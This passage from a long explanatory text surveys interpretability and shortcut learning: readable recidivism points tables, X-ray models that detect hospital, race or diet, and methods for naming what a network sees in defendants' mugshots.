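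The readmission model is called readable even though it used 3,956 features and had 4,456 terms. Caruana's team didn't try to go through them all, and instead showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. That helps a doctor understand one prediction, but a dangerous rule could easily be among the thousands of other terms. In a talk, Caruana (2017) said that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it, but probably no expert could do that for a model with 4,456 terms.

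### Points tables for recidivism

Recidivism models can be much smaller. A points table gives a few whole numbers to add up by hand, as in this invented example:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +2 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +2 |
| Broke prison rules | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −2 |

The table predicts a new arrest for anyone with 3 points or more. A 22-year-old with six prior arrests gets 4 points, and a 45-year-old with the same record gets 0. A rule list is even simpler. It might predict a new arrest for anyone under 23 with a prior arrest, then for anyone else with more than five prior arrests, and no new arrest for the rest.

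Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, built points tables from the records of 33,796 people who left prisons in 15 American states in 1994. They used 48 yes-or-no features to predict six kinds of arrest within three years. Earlier tables usually came from fitting a regression and rounding its weights. Zeng's team instead had a computer search directly for short tables of whole numbers that predicted well. These tables were often as accurate as the best black-box models. Older methods for building decision trees were less accurate, and the trees they produced were not always easy to read.

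Wang, Han and colleagues tested readable models in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020). Some were newer points tables that give probabilities, and others were made of curves like those for pneumonia. The team used records from Broward County and Kentucky to predict six types of crime over six months and over two years. Black-box models were not significantly better on any of these 12 problems. Several of the readable models also predicted better than COMPAS, whose formula is secret, and the Public Safety Assessment, a published points table that many American courts use.

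Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard for readability than Caruana's team did. They classed ordinary logistic regression as unreadable when it used too many features, even though every weight was visible.

The models did worse when the researchers trained them in one place and tested them in the other. In Broward County 45.5% of people had a new charge within two years, but in Kentucky only 20.4% had one that led to a conviction. A model from Broward would therefore overestimate the risk for most people in Kentucky. But Wang and colleagues judged their models by AUC, which depends only on how well a model ranks people, so the difference in rates can't fully explain the drop. The Kentucky data also counted only charges that ended in conviction, so some of the drop may come from the different labels rather than from differences between the people. Someone reading a points table can see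 that it gives 2 points for youth, but can't tell from the table whether 2 is the right number in another state. Wang's team recommends training a separate model for each place and updating it regularly.

Problems like the asthma rule can occur in these records too. Zeng's data included a feature for whether a prisoner left on parole or probation. The weight on that feature would reflect both the parole board's opinion of the prisoner and the effect of supervision after release. If supervision prevented some crimes, the model could make parolees look safe, and an official might conclude that they didn't need supervising.

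### When people can see the formula

Caruana's team found the asthma term by examining a model carefully before anyone used it. A judge or doctor who uses a model every day must instead notice when it is wrong about a particular case. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people notice such errors, using four experiments with 3,800 online workers.

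The workers estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Every version made the same predictions on the main test cases, so only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers had made up the last apartment, a strange one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment much too high.

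People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. On the strange apartment, people who could see a formula corrected the price less than those who couldn't.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the strange price |
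|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices ten times lower | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's prediction | Worse |
| 4, with warning | 403 | Message about the unusual layout | No significant difference |

The effect was moderate. The test statistics imply a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment, and a little over 0.3 in the second and among people in the fourth who got no warning. If the answers followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.35 would mean that a random person without the formula corrected the price more than a random person with it about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the formula made no difference.

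Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. The result of the warning message fits this explanation, as does the third experiment, in which people had to study each apartment before they saw the model. But people in that experiment could also see their first estimate when they gave their final answer, which may have kept them from moving too far towards the model's price.

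The participants were online workers pricing apartments, and a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous might react differently to a formula in which it lowers the predicted risk. The experiments weaken the claim that a readable model will keep its users from following bad predictions, but not the case for having experts read a model before release. The researchers knew which apartments the model would misprice because they had read its formula and seen how much it added for a bathroom.

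They suggest warning people about unusual cases, hiding the formula until someone asks for it, and having people make their own estimate before they see the model's. The Dutch probation software showed workers OxRec's result first.

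## X-rays: models that read the hospital, the patient's race and the patient's diet

Caruana's team found the asthma rule because one of the terms in their model was labelled "asthma". Models that read X-rays take in tens of thousands of unlabelled pixels, none of which means much alone, and a typical network combines them using about seven million weights. Nobody can read a formula that large, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what the model relies on. They test it at another hospital, train it to predict something else, or alter the images.

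### Pneumonia and the name of the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The 158,323 images came from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled positive for pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

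To test a model externally, researchers measure its accuracy on held-out patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. They then run the unchanged model on another hospital's images and compare the results. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Training data | Held-out patients, same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
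| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the model trained on both did about as well as the models trained on one, with an AUC of 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. Its combined AUC makes it look much better than the others, but in nearly three-quarters of the pairs behind that figure, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it came from the NIH. A model could rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

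The 0.931 was misleading because much of it came from telling two hospitals apart, so the fall to 0.815 doesn't mean that the model was worse at finding pneumonia in Indiana. It did slightly better there than the other two models, although these figures are rough because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

Mount Sinai's high rate has two likely causes. Most of its images were portable scans of patients too ill to go to the radiology department, and images were labeled as pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Labels had a similar problem in the example of the two invented probation offices, where they depended on who had checked the records.

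To test whether a network could recognise a hospital from a chest X-ray, Zech and colleagues trained a new one on the same images, replacing the pneumonia label with the name of the hospital system. On held-out images, it correctly identified 99.95% of those from the NIH and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to tell left from right, but most other parts of the image also contained clues to the hospital.

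This kind of test proves that a network can extract the information from the images, but not that the pneumonia model used it. To find out whether it did, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
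|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing the hospital didn't help predict pneumonia, the model did equally well everywhere. The more it helped, the better the model did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it tended to do on those from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut, though the Indiana results again depend on 39 cases.

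Training a model for one hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's portable scans of ward patients from those of emergency patients with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The researchers discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed.

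External testing can miss a shortcut that exists at every hospital. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model that detects the tube may look accurate everywhere and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than a shortcut. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 between two sets of patients at the same institution.

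### COVID-19, text markers and shoulders

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) noted that several groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the X-ray markers, would then perfectly separate the positive images from the negative ones.

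*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a rebuilt dataset of this kind, with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific articles and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. A second dataset seemed safer because both its positive and its negative images came from the region of Valencia in Spain. The model trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish ones. The model trained on the Spanish images did no better on images from the other dataset, with an AUC of 0.995 on Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset.

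The drop probably wasn't caused by the network being too complex, because simpler models had the same problem. So did designs that other groups had made specially for COVID-19. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. They checked this because articles tend to print X-rays with obvious signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so "positive" could have meant different things.

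To find out what the models relied on, the researchers made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributed to the prediction. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders. Because these maps give only a clue, the researchers checked them by editing the images. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image and, as a control, swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

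With the new marker, the predicted chance of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only four of the random patches raised it as much. For the positive image, the chance fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the model still had plenty of other evidence, real or spurious. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the predicted chance. The researchers found the same effects in a random sample of images. Such an edit shows that a model uses a specific part of the image, which a test at another hospital can't show.

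Removing a shortcut is harder than finding it. When the researchers cropped the images to the central 75%, which cut off the text markers, and retrained the models, accuracy at the other hospitals did not improve. The likely reason is that the images contained many other signs of their source, such as the size of the lungs in the frame. So even when cropping doesn't help, the original model may have been using the part that was removed. The reverse test is also inconclusive. Another group found that models still did well when given only the borders of the images, without the lungs. This shows that the borders contain information about the label in that dataset, but a model given the whole image might use something else.

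DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They reason that half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals and that some of the rest probably came from shortcuts that work in both datasets, such as the patient's sex. More men than women had COVID-19 in both, and the same type of network could recognise sex almost perfectly. The argument is plausible, but it shows only that the models could have used sex, so "a minority" is more an educated guess than a measurement.

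Better data helped more than cropping. DeGrave trained a model on positive and negative images from the same Spanish hospitals and the same period. It had about one-twentieth as many training images as the earlier Spanish model, yet its AUC on the first dataset was 0.80 instead of 0.70. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* also suggests that the way images are collected matters. It found giveaway differences in sharpness and contrast in a popular COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

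### Race, in images that no longer look like X-rays

Networks can also detect a patient's race in X-rays, a signal that, unlike a marker in the corner of the image, people can't see even when told about it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or white, using chest X-rays of about 209,000 people from three American collections. The networks did this almost perfectly, and nearly as well on collections they had not trained on, although radiologists generally believe it is impossible. Networks could also predict race from CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of hands and necks, though usually less accurately.

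The researchers then tried to find the signal by testing whether known differences between groups could predict race without the image, and by removing parts of the image to see when the signal disappeared. Most of the figures below are for identifying Black patients.

| Information available to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole chest X-ray, same collection | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Whole chest X-ray, another collection | 0.96 to 0.98 |
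| Body mass index only | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Recorded diseases only | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diseases and body size | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| X-ray without its brightest parts, such as bone | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| X-ray with the regions highlighted by saliency maps covered | 0.67 or more |

In the most striking test, the researchers filtered the images more and more heavily and measured how well networks could still predict race. A low-pass filter keeps gradual changes in brightness, which form the broad shapes, while a high-pass filter keeps rapid changes, which form edges and fine texture. Accuracy stayed high under low-pass filtering until the images were badly degraded. Under high-pass filtering, it stayed high even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

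The researchers also could not locate the signal by covering parts of the image. They divided each image into nine squares, and removing any one of them made little difference. In most cases, a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image.

These tests show that the signal is spread widely across the image and across coarse and fine detail, but they don't show what the signal is. When the researchers trained a new network on degraded images, they learned that some signal remained, but the new network may have used a different signal from the one the original network used.

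The paper's summary says that the networks don't rely on proxies for race, which goes too far. The researchers ruled out only the proxies they had measured, often with a simple number such as average tissue density, and many slight differences in anatomy or scanning could still act together as a proxy. In one test, they trained on images in which the groups had the same mix of diseases, and the AUC was only 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute, or balancing the groups may just have lowered the AUC by leaving fewer images for training. In the discussion, the researchers say more carefully that they could not identify any specific feature that explained the result.

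Differences in scanning are a possible but less likely explanation, because networks still recognised race when the researchers trained them on images from one type of machine or one hospital. But the result may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tried the same task with ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but their race predictions were less accurate and did not carry over well. The experiments suggest that the race predictions relied on known differences between the groups of patients.

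Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race, citing earlier studies in which chest X-ray models missed disease more often in Black patients. Their own experiments don't show that models use race to diagnose disease. A network can learn to identify race when trained to do so, but one trained to detect pneumonia may not use that information. The earlier disparities could also have other causes, such as less accurate labels for some patients.

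This is difficult to test directly. DeGrave and colleagues could swap a marker because they knew where it was, but nobody knows what to change in an X-ray to alter the patient's apparent race. For the same reason, it is hard to remove race from the images and produce a "colour-blind" model. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that developers measure a model's accuracy separately for each racial group, which can reveal harm even if its cause remains unknown.

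### Knees, beer and refried beans

Race might have some physical trace in a chest, but predicting people's diet from knee X-rays sounds absurd. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health chose that task and trained a small network to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans. According to *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025), the data were more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 people, taken at five clinical sites for one arthritis research project. Within that project, the AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

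With so many patients, these results are unlikely to be chance, unlike the coin tosses in the probation file. The researchers think the network recognised circumstances that correlate with diet, such as the site or the equipment, rather than a physical trace of beans in the knee. An earlier study from the same project, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), identified the clinical site from the X-ray with over 95% accuracy and found that patients differed considerably between sites.

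A modest difference in diet between sites would be enough. If two sites were the same size, and 60% of patients avoided beans at one and 40% at the other, ranking patients by site alone would give an AUC of 0.60, close to the figure for beans.

The researchers tried to remove such clues, with little success. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* quotes Hill as saying that a network prevented from learning one clue "will instead learn another it previously ignored". The networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. But according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the researchers warn that a model able to learn such a variable doesn't necessarily use it for another task, and that their result "merely establishes potential".

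The beer result may have a basis in anatomy. Knees vary with sex, age and weight, all of which could be related to who drinks beer. The network is still useless as a test for beer drinking, but using anatomy as a proxy for diet is different from detecting the make of the scanner.

A prediction that sounds implausible can also be medically useful. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions a network that predicted from knee X-rays how much pain patients felt, and helped account for differences in pain between racial groups that doctors could not explain. It might also have sounded odd that a knee X-ray contains signs of pain that doctors miss. People can't distinguish this finding from the one about beans by accuracy alone.

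### Newer models and attempts at correction

These four studies used fairly small networks, each trained for a particular task. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained once on a huge collection of images, and add a simple classifier for each diagnosis. One might expect the larger collections to make predictions depend less on the hospital.

The evidence so far suggests that an X-ray's source still affects how models represent it. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, compared 18 public models released between 2020 and 2026. For each X-ray, they listed the ten images that each model represented as most similar, then measured how much the lists overlapped. On average, two models shared fewer than one of the ten images. Agreement between models on chest X-rays depended more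 on the source of the images and the angle of the beam than on the medical findings. No model was significantly better than chance at matching radiologists' judgments about which X-rays were clinically alike.

This shows that an image's source strongly influences how these models represent it. As with race, it doesn't show that a classifier built on one of them uses the source to make a diagnosis. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) warns that models that learn from X-rays and written reports together could have another problem, because the images and reports may both reflect the habits of the same source. It also says that transferring models to other institutions remains difficult.

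Models that read microscope slides have similar trouble with scanners. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) tested five of these models on slides scanned by several machines. The models tended to group the images by scanner instead of by tissue sample. The researchers then trained an extra step to reduce the scanner's influence, which made the results more consistent and predictions about a cancer gene, EGFR, more accurate. However, they tested this on their own scanned slides, and a new hospital may differ in other ways, such as how it prepares the tissue.

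Another approach is to adapt the model to each place. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) says that chest X-ray models often get worse at new institutions, and that an earlier study by the same team closed much of the gap for Thai patients by adapting a model to local data. The team has since tested its system across a network of Thai hospitals. Local adaptation may well be the most practical solution, but the work has to be repeated in new places. It could also teach the model local shortcuts, as the scanners in Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department might have done.

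## Mugshots: naming what an algorithm saw in defendants' faces

Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks could recognise race in chest X-rays, but nobody could say what in the images revealed it. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan had a similar problem with mugshots. Their network predicted which defendants a judge would jail, and known facial traits only partly explained how. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), they developed a way for people to put such a pattern into words.

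They built the network as a model of the judges, to get new ideas about why judges jail some people and release others. They did not intend it for use in court.

### How much the face predicts

In the United States, a judge usually decides within two days of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan used data on arrests from 2017 to early 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. They trained their models on 22,696 cases and measured accuracy on 9,604 cases involving other defendants. About 23% of the defendants stayed in jail. The researchers set aside another 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted their article, then repeated the main analyses on them and got similar results.

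One model used the current charge, prior record, age and sex, and the other, a neural network, used only the pixels of the mugshot. The table compares the neural network alone with the two models combined.

| Information used | AUC | Variation in decisions explained |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshot only | 0.625 | 3% |
| Mugshot, charge, record, age and sex | 0.780 | 11% |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The mugshot alone improves on that by 0.125, which is 45% of the combined model's improvement of 0.28. Measured by variation explained, the mugshot's share is 27%. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore say that the face accounts for between a quarter and nearly a half of the predictable variation. That is a share of only what the combined model explains, and the model leaves 89% of the total variation unexplained.

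These shares also don't show how much predictive information the face adds to the court records, because a mugshot reveals a person's sex and approximate age, which the records also contain. Dell and Rambachan (2026) say in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data* that the mugshot predicts detention beyond the charge, the defendant's record and demographics. That is probably right, but the original article's main table of controls leaves out the charge and the defendant's record, so it can't show how much the mugshot adds to all three.

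Defendants in the quarter with the highest mugshot scores went to jail 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the lowest quarter. People arrested for violent crimes went to jail only 4.8 points more often than those arrested for non-violent crimes. This comparison slightly favors the mugshot score, which combines everything visible in the picture, including sex, while "violent" is a single yes-or-no feature. Men went to jail 10.2 points more often than women.

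*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) trained a separate model for each judge and found that small, readable formulas could generally capture their decisions, although judges sometimes treated similar defendants very differently. A defendant's face could still affect some decisions, since a formula based on charge and record may predict many decisions well but not all of them.

### Ruling out the obvious

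Psychologists already knew that people react to how attractive, competent, dominant or trustworthy a face looks. The researchers had online workers rate the mugshots for these traits, and added age, sex, race and skin tone.

To account for anything else people might notice, the researchers showed workers pairs of defendants of the same sex and race and a similar age, and asked which one the judge had jailed. The workers earned a bonus for each correct answer and were told the right answer after each guess, but they were correct only 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance.

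All these features together, including the workers' guesses, explained 22% of the variation in the network's predictions, and sex alone explained 20%. Before the researchers controlled for the features, a 10-point rise in the network's prediction went with a 7.0-point rise in the actual detention rate. After they did, it went with a 6.2-point rise, so the network was using something that neither the psychologists nor the workers had identified.

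### Altering a face in steps

Saliency maps, which helped DeGrave and colleagues find the text markers in X-rays, were not much use here. When Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a network that predicted age, it highlighted almost the whole face, because age shows nearly everywhere. A saliency map also doesn't show whether a feature should be bigger or smaller. Comparing real mugshots is also hard, because any two people differ in many ways unrelated to detention.

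The researchers instead altered one face at a time. They first trained two competing networks on the mugshots. One, the generator, turned a list of numbers into a picture of a face, and the other classified pictures as real or generated. As the second network got better at spotting fakes, the generator had to produce more realistic faces.

A small change in the generator's numbers produces a slightly different face. To raise the predicted chance of detention, a computer repeats this step many times:

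new numbers = old numbers + step size × gradient

The gradient lists how fast the prediction rises as each number increases. In an invented example with only two numbers, one controlling the beard and the other the lighting, the prediction in percentage points might be

20 + 6 × beard + 2 × lighting

The gradient is then (6, 2). Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, the beard number rises by 0.6 and the lighting number by 0.2, which raises the prediction from 20% to 24%. A real generator has many more numbers, none of them labeled. Applying the same steps directly to the pixels would soon produce an image that no longer looks like a face.

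The researchers tested the method on age before using it on detention. Workers who saw pairs of altered faces picked the older one 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions of the difference mentioned age or hair colour.

### Well groomed and heavy-faced

In one pair of pictures, the predicted chance of jail was 13% for one version of a face and 41% for the other. The researchers showed 50 such pairs to each of 54 workers, who guessed which version was more likely to go to jail and then learned the answer. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time. When they described the difference in their own words, nearly 40% mentioned grooming, using words such as "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy".

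Ludwig and Mullainathan left the naming to outsiders because of what they call the Rorschach test problem. If they had studied the pictures themselves, they might have read their own ideas into them, as people do with inkblots. They take the workers' agreement as a sign that the pictures conveyed something, but agreement alone is weak evidence, because the students in the Chapmans' experiments also agreed on signs that were not there. As a stronger check, 343 new workers rated the real mugshots for grooming on a nine-point scale. Their ratings correlated with the network's predictions, which should not have happened if the first group had imagined the pattern. Two workers' ratings of the same mugshot had a correlation of only 0.14, but averaging about 11 ratings per picture removed much of the noise.

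To find a second trait, the researchers retrained the network on pairs of jailed and released defendants matched on grooming and skin tone, so that it couldn't use either to tell them apart. They altered faces again and showed them to 52 workers. About 22% of the workers' comments referred to a wide, round or full face, which the researchers called "heavy-faced".

Judges were more likely to release defendants with either trait. The table gives the differences in the actual detention rate, in percentage points. The controls are demographics, the older facial traits, workers' guesses and the other new trait.

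| Comparison | Well groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter and bottom quarter | −5.5 | −7.0 |
| One standard deviation higher | −2.0 | −2.8 |
| One standard deviation higher, with controls | −1.0 | −2.6 |

With the controls, the effect of grooming halves and is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level, while the effect of a heavy face hardly changes. The second effect is also less intuitive, since many people would guess that looking scruffy hurts a defendant but few would guess that a fuller face helps.

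To learn what practitioners knew, the researchers asked fifteen staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide. The staff talked about criminal records, misunderstandings of the law and judges' failure to appreciate defendants' circumstances. Race was the only aspect of appearance they brought up. After looking at pairs of mugshots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face, so the traits were not completely new to them.

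The practitioners were also much better than the online workers at predicting what judges had done. In 360 forecasts, they did about as well as the network, and their forecasts combined with the network's explained twice as much as either did alone. This suggests that they had noticed things in the faces that the network did not detect, although 15 people is a small sample.

### What the names leave out

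The older features alone explain 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. Adding the two new traits raises this to 27%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

However, some of the other 73% may be noise, because the predictions can vary between faces in ways unrelated to judges' behavior. The judges' actual decisions are a more useful measure. All the features together explain 2.2% of the variation in those decisions, and adding the network's prediction raises this to 3.9%. By this measure, the unnamed part accounts for a little under half of the variation that the face explains.

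The names also don't match the network's signal exactly. Ratings of heavy-facedness still predicted detention after the researchers controlled for the network's prediction, so the ratings contained information that the prediction didn't. The researchers could look for a third trait, but each round requires matching defendants on more traits, and they don't know how many rounds are possible. The method also can't find traits that people have no concept for.

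Another problem is that an altered face can change in several ways at once, like the beard and the lighting in the invented example. In the second round, some pairs still differed slightly in grooming, and perhaps in age, despite the matching. Rating real mugshots helps, because each rater judges only one trait. But if the generator drew tattoos badly, nobody looking at its pictures would name tattoos, even if they mattered a lot to judges.

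### Do judges react to these traits?

A trait can predict detention without influencing the judge, and the way Ludwig and Mullainathan defined detention makes this a serious possibility. They counted defendants as released if the judge let them go without payment or if they paid cash bail within three days. Someone whom the judge was willing to release but who couldn't raise the money counted as detained. If poorer defendants look less well groomed in their mugshots, grooming would predict detention even if it had no effect on judges' decisions.

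The researchers had workers rate the mugshots for signs of poverty and mental illness, and checked whether the defendant's arrest was for drugs. The correlations remained when they controlled for these factors. This is somewhat reassuring, but a stranger's impression of a mugshot is a crude measure of whether someone can pay bail.

They also ran an experiment in which poverty could play no part. They altered artificial faces to look more or less groomed, or more or less heavy, and attached charges and criminal records at random. Online workers then chose which of two defendants to jail. They more often chose the one with the worse record, as expected, but also the one who looked less groomed or had a thinner face. Looking less groomed had the same effect as a predicted rearrest risk 4 percentiles higher, and having a thinner face had the same effect as one 6 percentiles higher.

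This is good evidence that the traits can influence people, but the participants were not judges, and real hearings include police reports and lawyers' arguments. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that only a field experiment could settle the question. They suggest improving some defendants' grooming before a hearing, or varying the size of the screen in courts where defendants appear by video.

### Judges' decisions and new crimes

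Predicting whom judges jail is different from predicting who commits crimes. Wu and Zhang (2016) trained classifiers on photographs of 1,856 people, nearly half of them convicted criminals, and claimed in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* to have shown that a computer can infer criminality from a face. But a conviction is a court's decision, so if judges and juries react to faces, they help create the pattern that the classifiers learn.

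Ludwig and Mullainathan reject any claim that mugshots predict defendants' behaviour, and compare it to phrenology. Their data are a little more complicated than that, because released defendants with higher mugshot scores did have more new arrests. The researchers therefore asked whether judges might be using the face as a reasonable guide to risk. They compared three numbers:

- When the mugshot score rises by 10 points, the detention rate rises by 7.0 points.
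- When the mugshot score rises by 10 points, the rearrest rate among released defendants rises by 6.1 points.
- When a separate prediction of rearrest risk rises by 10 points, the detention rate rises by 6.1 points.

If judges cared about the face only as a sign of risk, a 7.0-point rise in detention would require an 11.4-point rise in rearrests (7.0 ÷ 0.61). The actual rise is about half that. Nobody knows how many of the jailed defendants would have been rearrested if released, but to make up the difference, the link between face and rearrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among them as among the released. The researchers tentatively conclude that judges are making a mistake.

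This is a reasonable reading, but the calculation covers only rearrest, and judges may also lawfully jail people who seem likely to flee. The rise in rearrests isn't clear evidence about crime, because police officers may react to the same faces.

### Later methods for text and images

Dell and Rambachan describe a growing family of methods that score each case, compare high scores with low ones, name the difference, and test the name on new data. They report that researchers have used altered electrocardiograms to find a new warning sign of sudden cardiac death.

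Text is harder to alter than faces, so researchers usually compare real documents and have a language model name the difference. In a 2026 study of child protection in Michigan, Baron and colleagues compared investigators' notes on families with similar recorded risk. The language model named five themes, such as evidence of injury and evidence of good care. These themes captured about 84% of the notes' power to predict whether an investigator would open a case.

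Other methods use a sparse autoencoder. A language model can turn a piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar texts get similar values. Each number usually mixes several ideas, which makes it hard to name. A sparse autoencoder converts the embedding e into a much longer list z, and then tries to rebuild the embedding from it:

z = ReLU(W × e + b)

rebuilt embedding = V × z

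ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A computer chooses W, V and b so that the rebuilt embedding is close to the original while almost every entry in z is zero. Each entry then tends to respond to a single idea. HypotheSAEs, a 2025 tool, keeps the entries that best predict an outcome. A language model then reads texts that score high and low on each entry and proposes a name for it.

Dell and Rambachan tried this on 2,951 survey answers in which people explained why they expected prices to rise. They aimed to predict how much inflation each person expected. The table gives the results on 589 held-out answers. Every model also used the same ten basic features of the respondents.

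| Added to the basic features | Variation in expected inflation explained |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8% |
| 20 named ideas | 14.7% |
| The 20 autoencoder entries behind those names | 16.7% |
| 479 features that researchers coded by hand | 18.4% |

The named ideas achieved 51% of the improvement from the hand-coded features, with a tiny fraction of the labour. Some of them, such as blaming President Biden by nickname, had not been captured well by the hand-coding. But the autoencoder entries themselves achieved 77%, so about a third of their contribution was lost when the language model put them into words. The mugshot study has the same weakness, because a short name rarely captures everything a model uses.

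Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to other material too. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses them to list differences between chatbots' answers, such as whether they end with an offer of further help. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends them to image models and argues that each proposed explanation should be testable with controlled experiments.

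Methods that propose hundreds of names will produce many false ones by chance, like the coin tosses in the probation file. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore recommends combining them with statistical tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses. Dell and Rambachan cite an earlier system that proposed 3,296 differences between sets of texts. At the usual 5% level, about 165 would have passed by chance even if none were real. After a correction for the number of tests, 13 remained.

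## Number lists and mislabelled images: signals in training data that readers cannot see

Ludwig and Mullainathan could name part of what their network detected because people recognised it in the altered faces. People cannot see other patterns, such as the traces of race in X-rays, however long they look. In two experiments, one with photographs and one with lists of numbers, researchers made training data that look mislabelled or meaningless to a person, and found that models still learned something from them.

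### Photographs with the wrong labels

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered to make a model misclassify it, usually so slightly that people see no difference. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations change patterns that really help to tell images apart. Researchers had previously tended to regard the errors as flukes.

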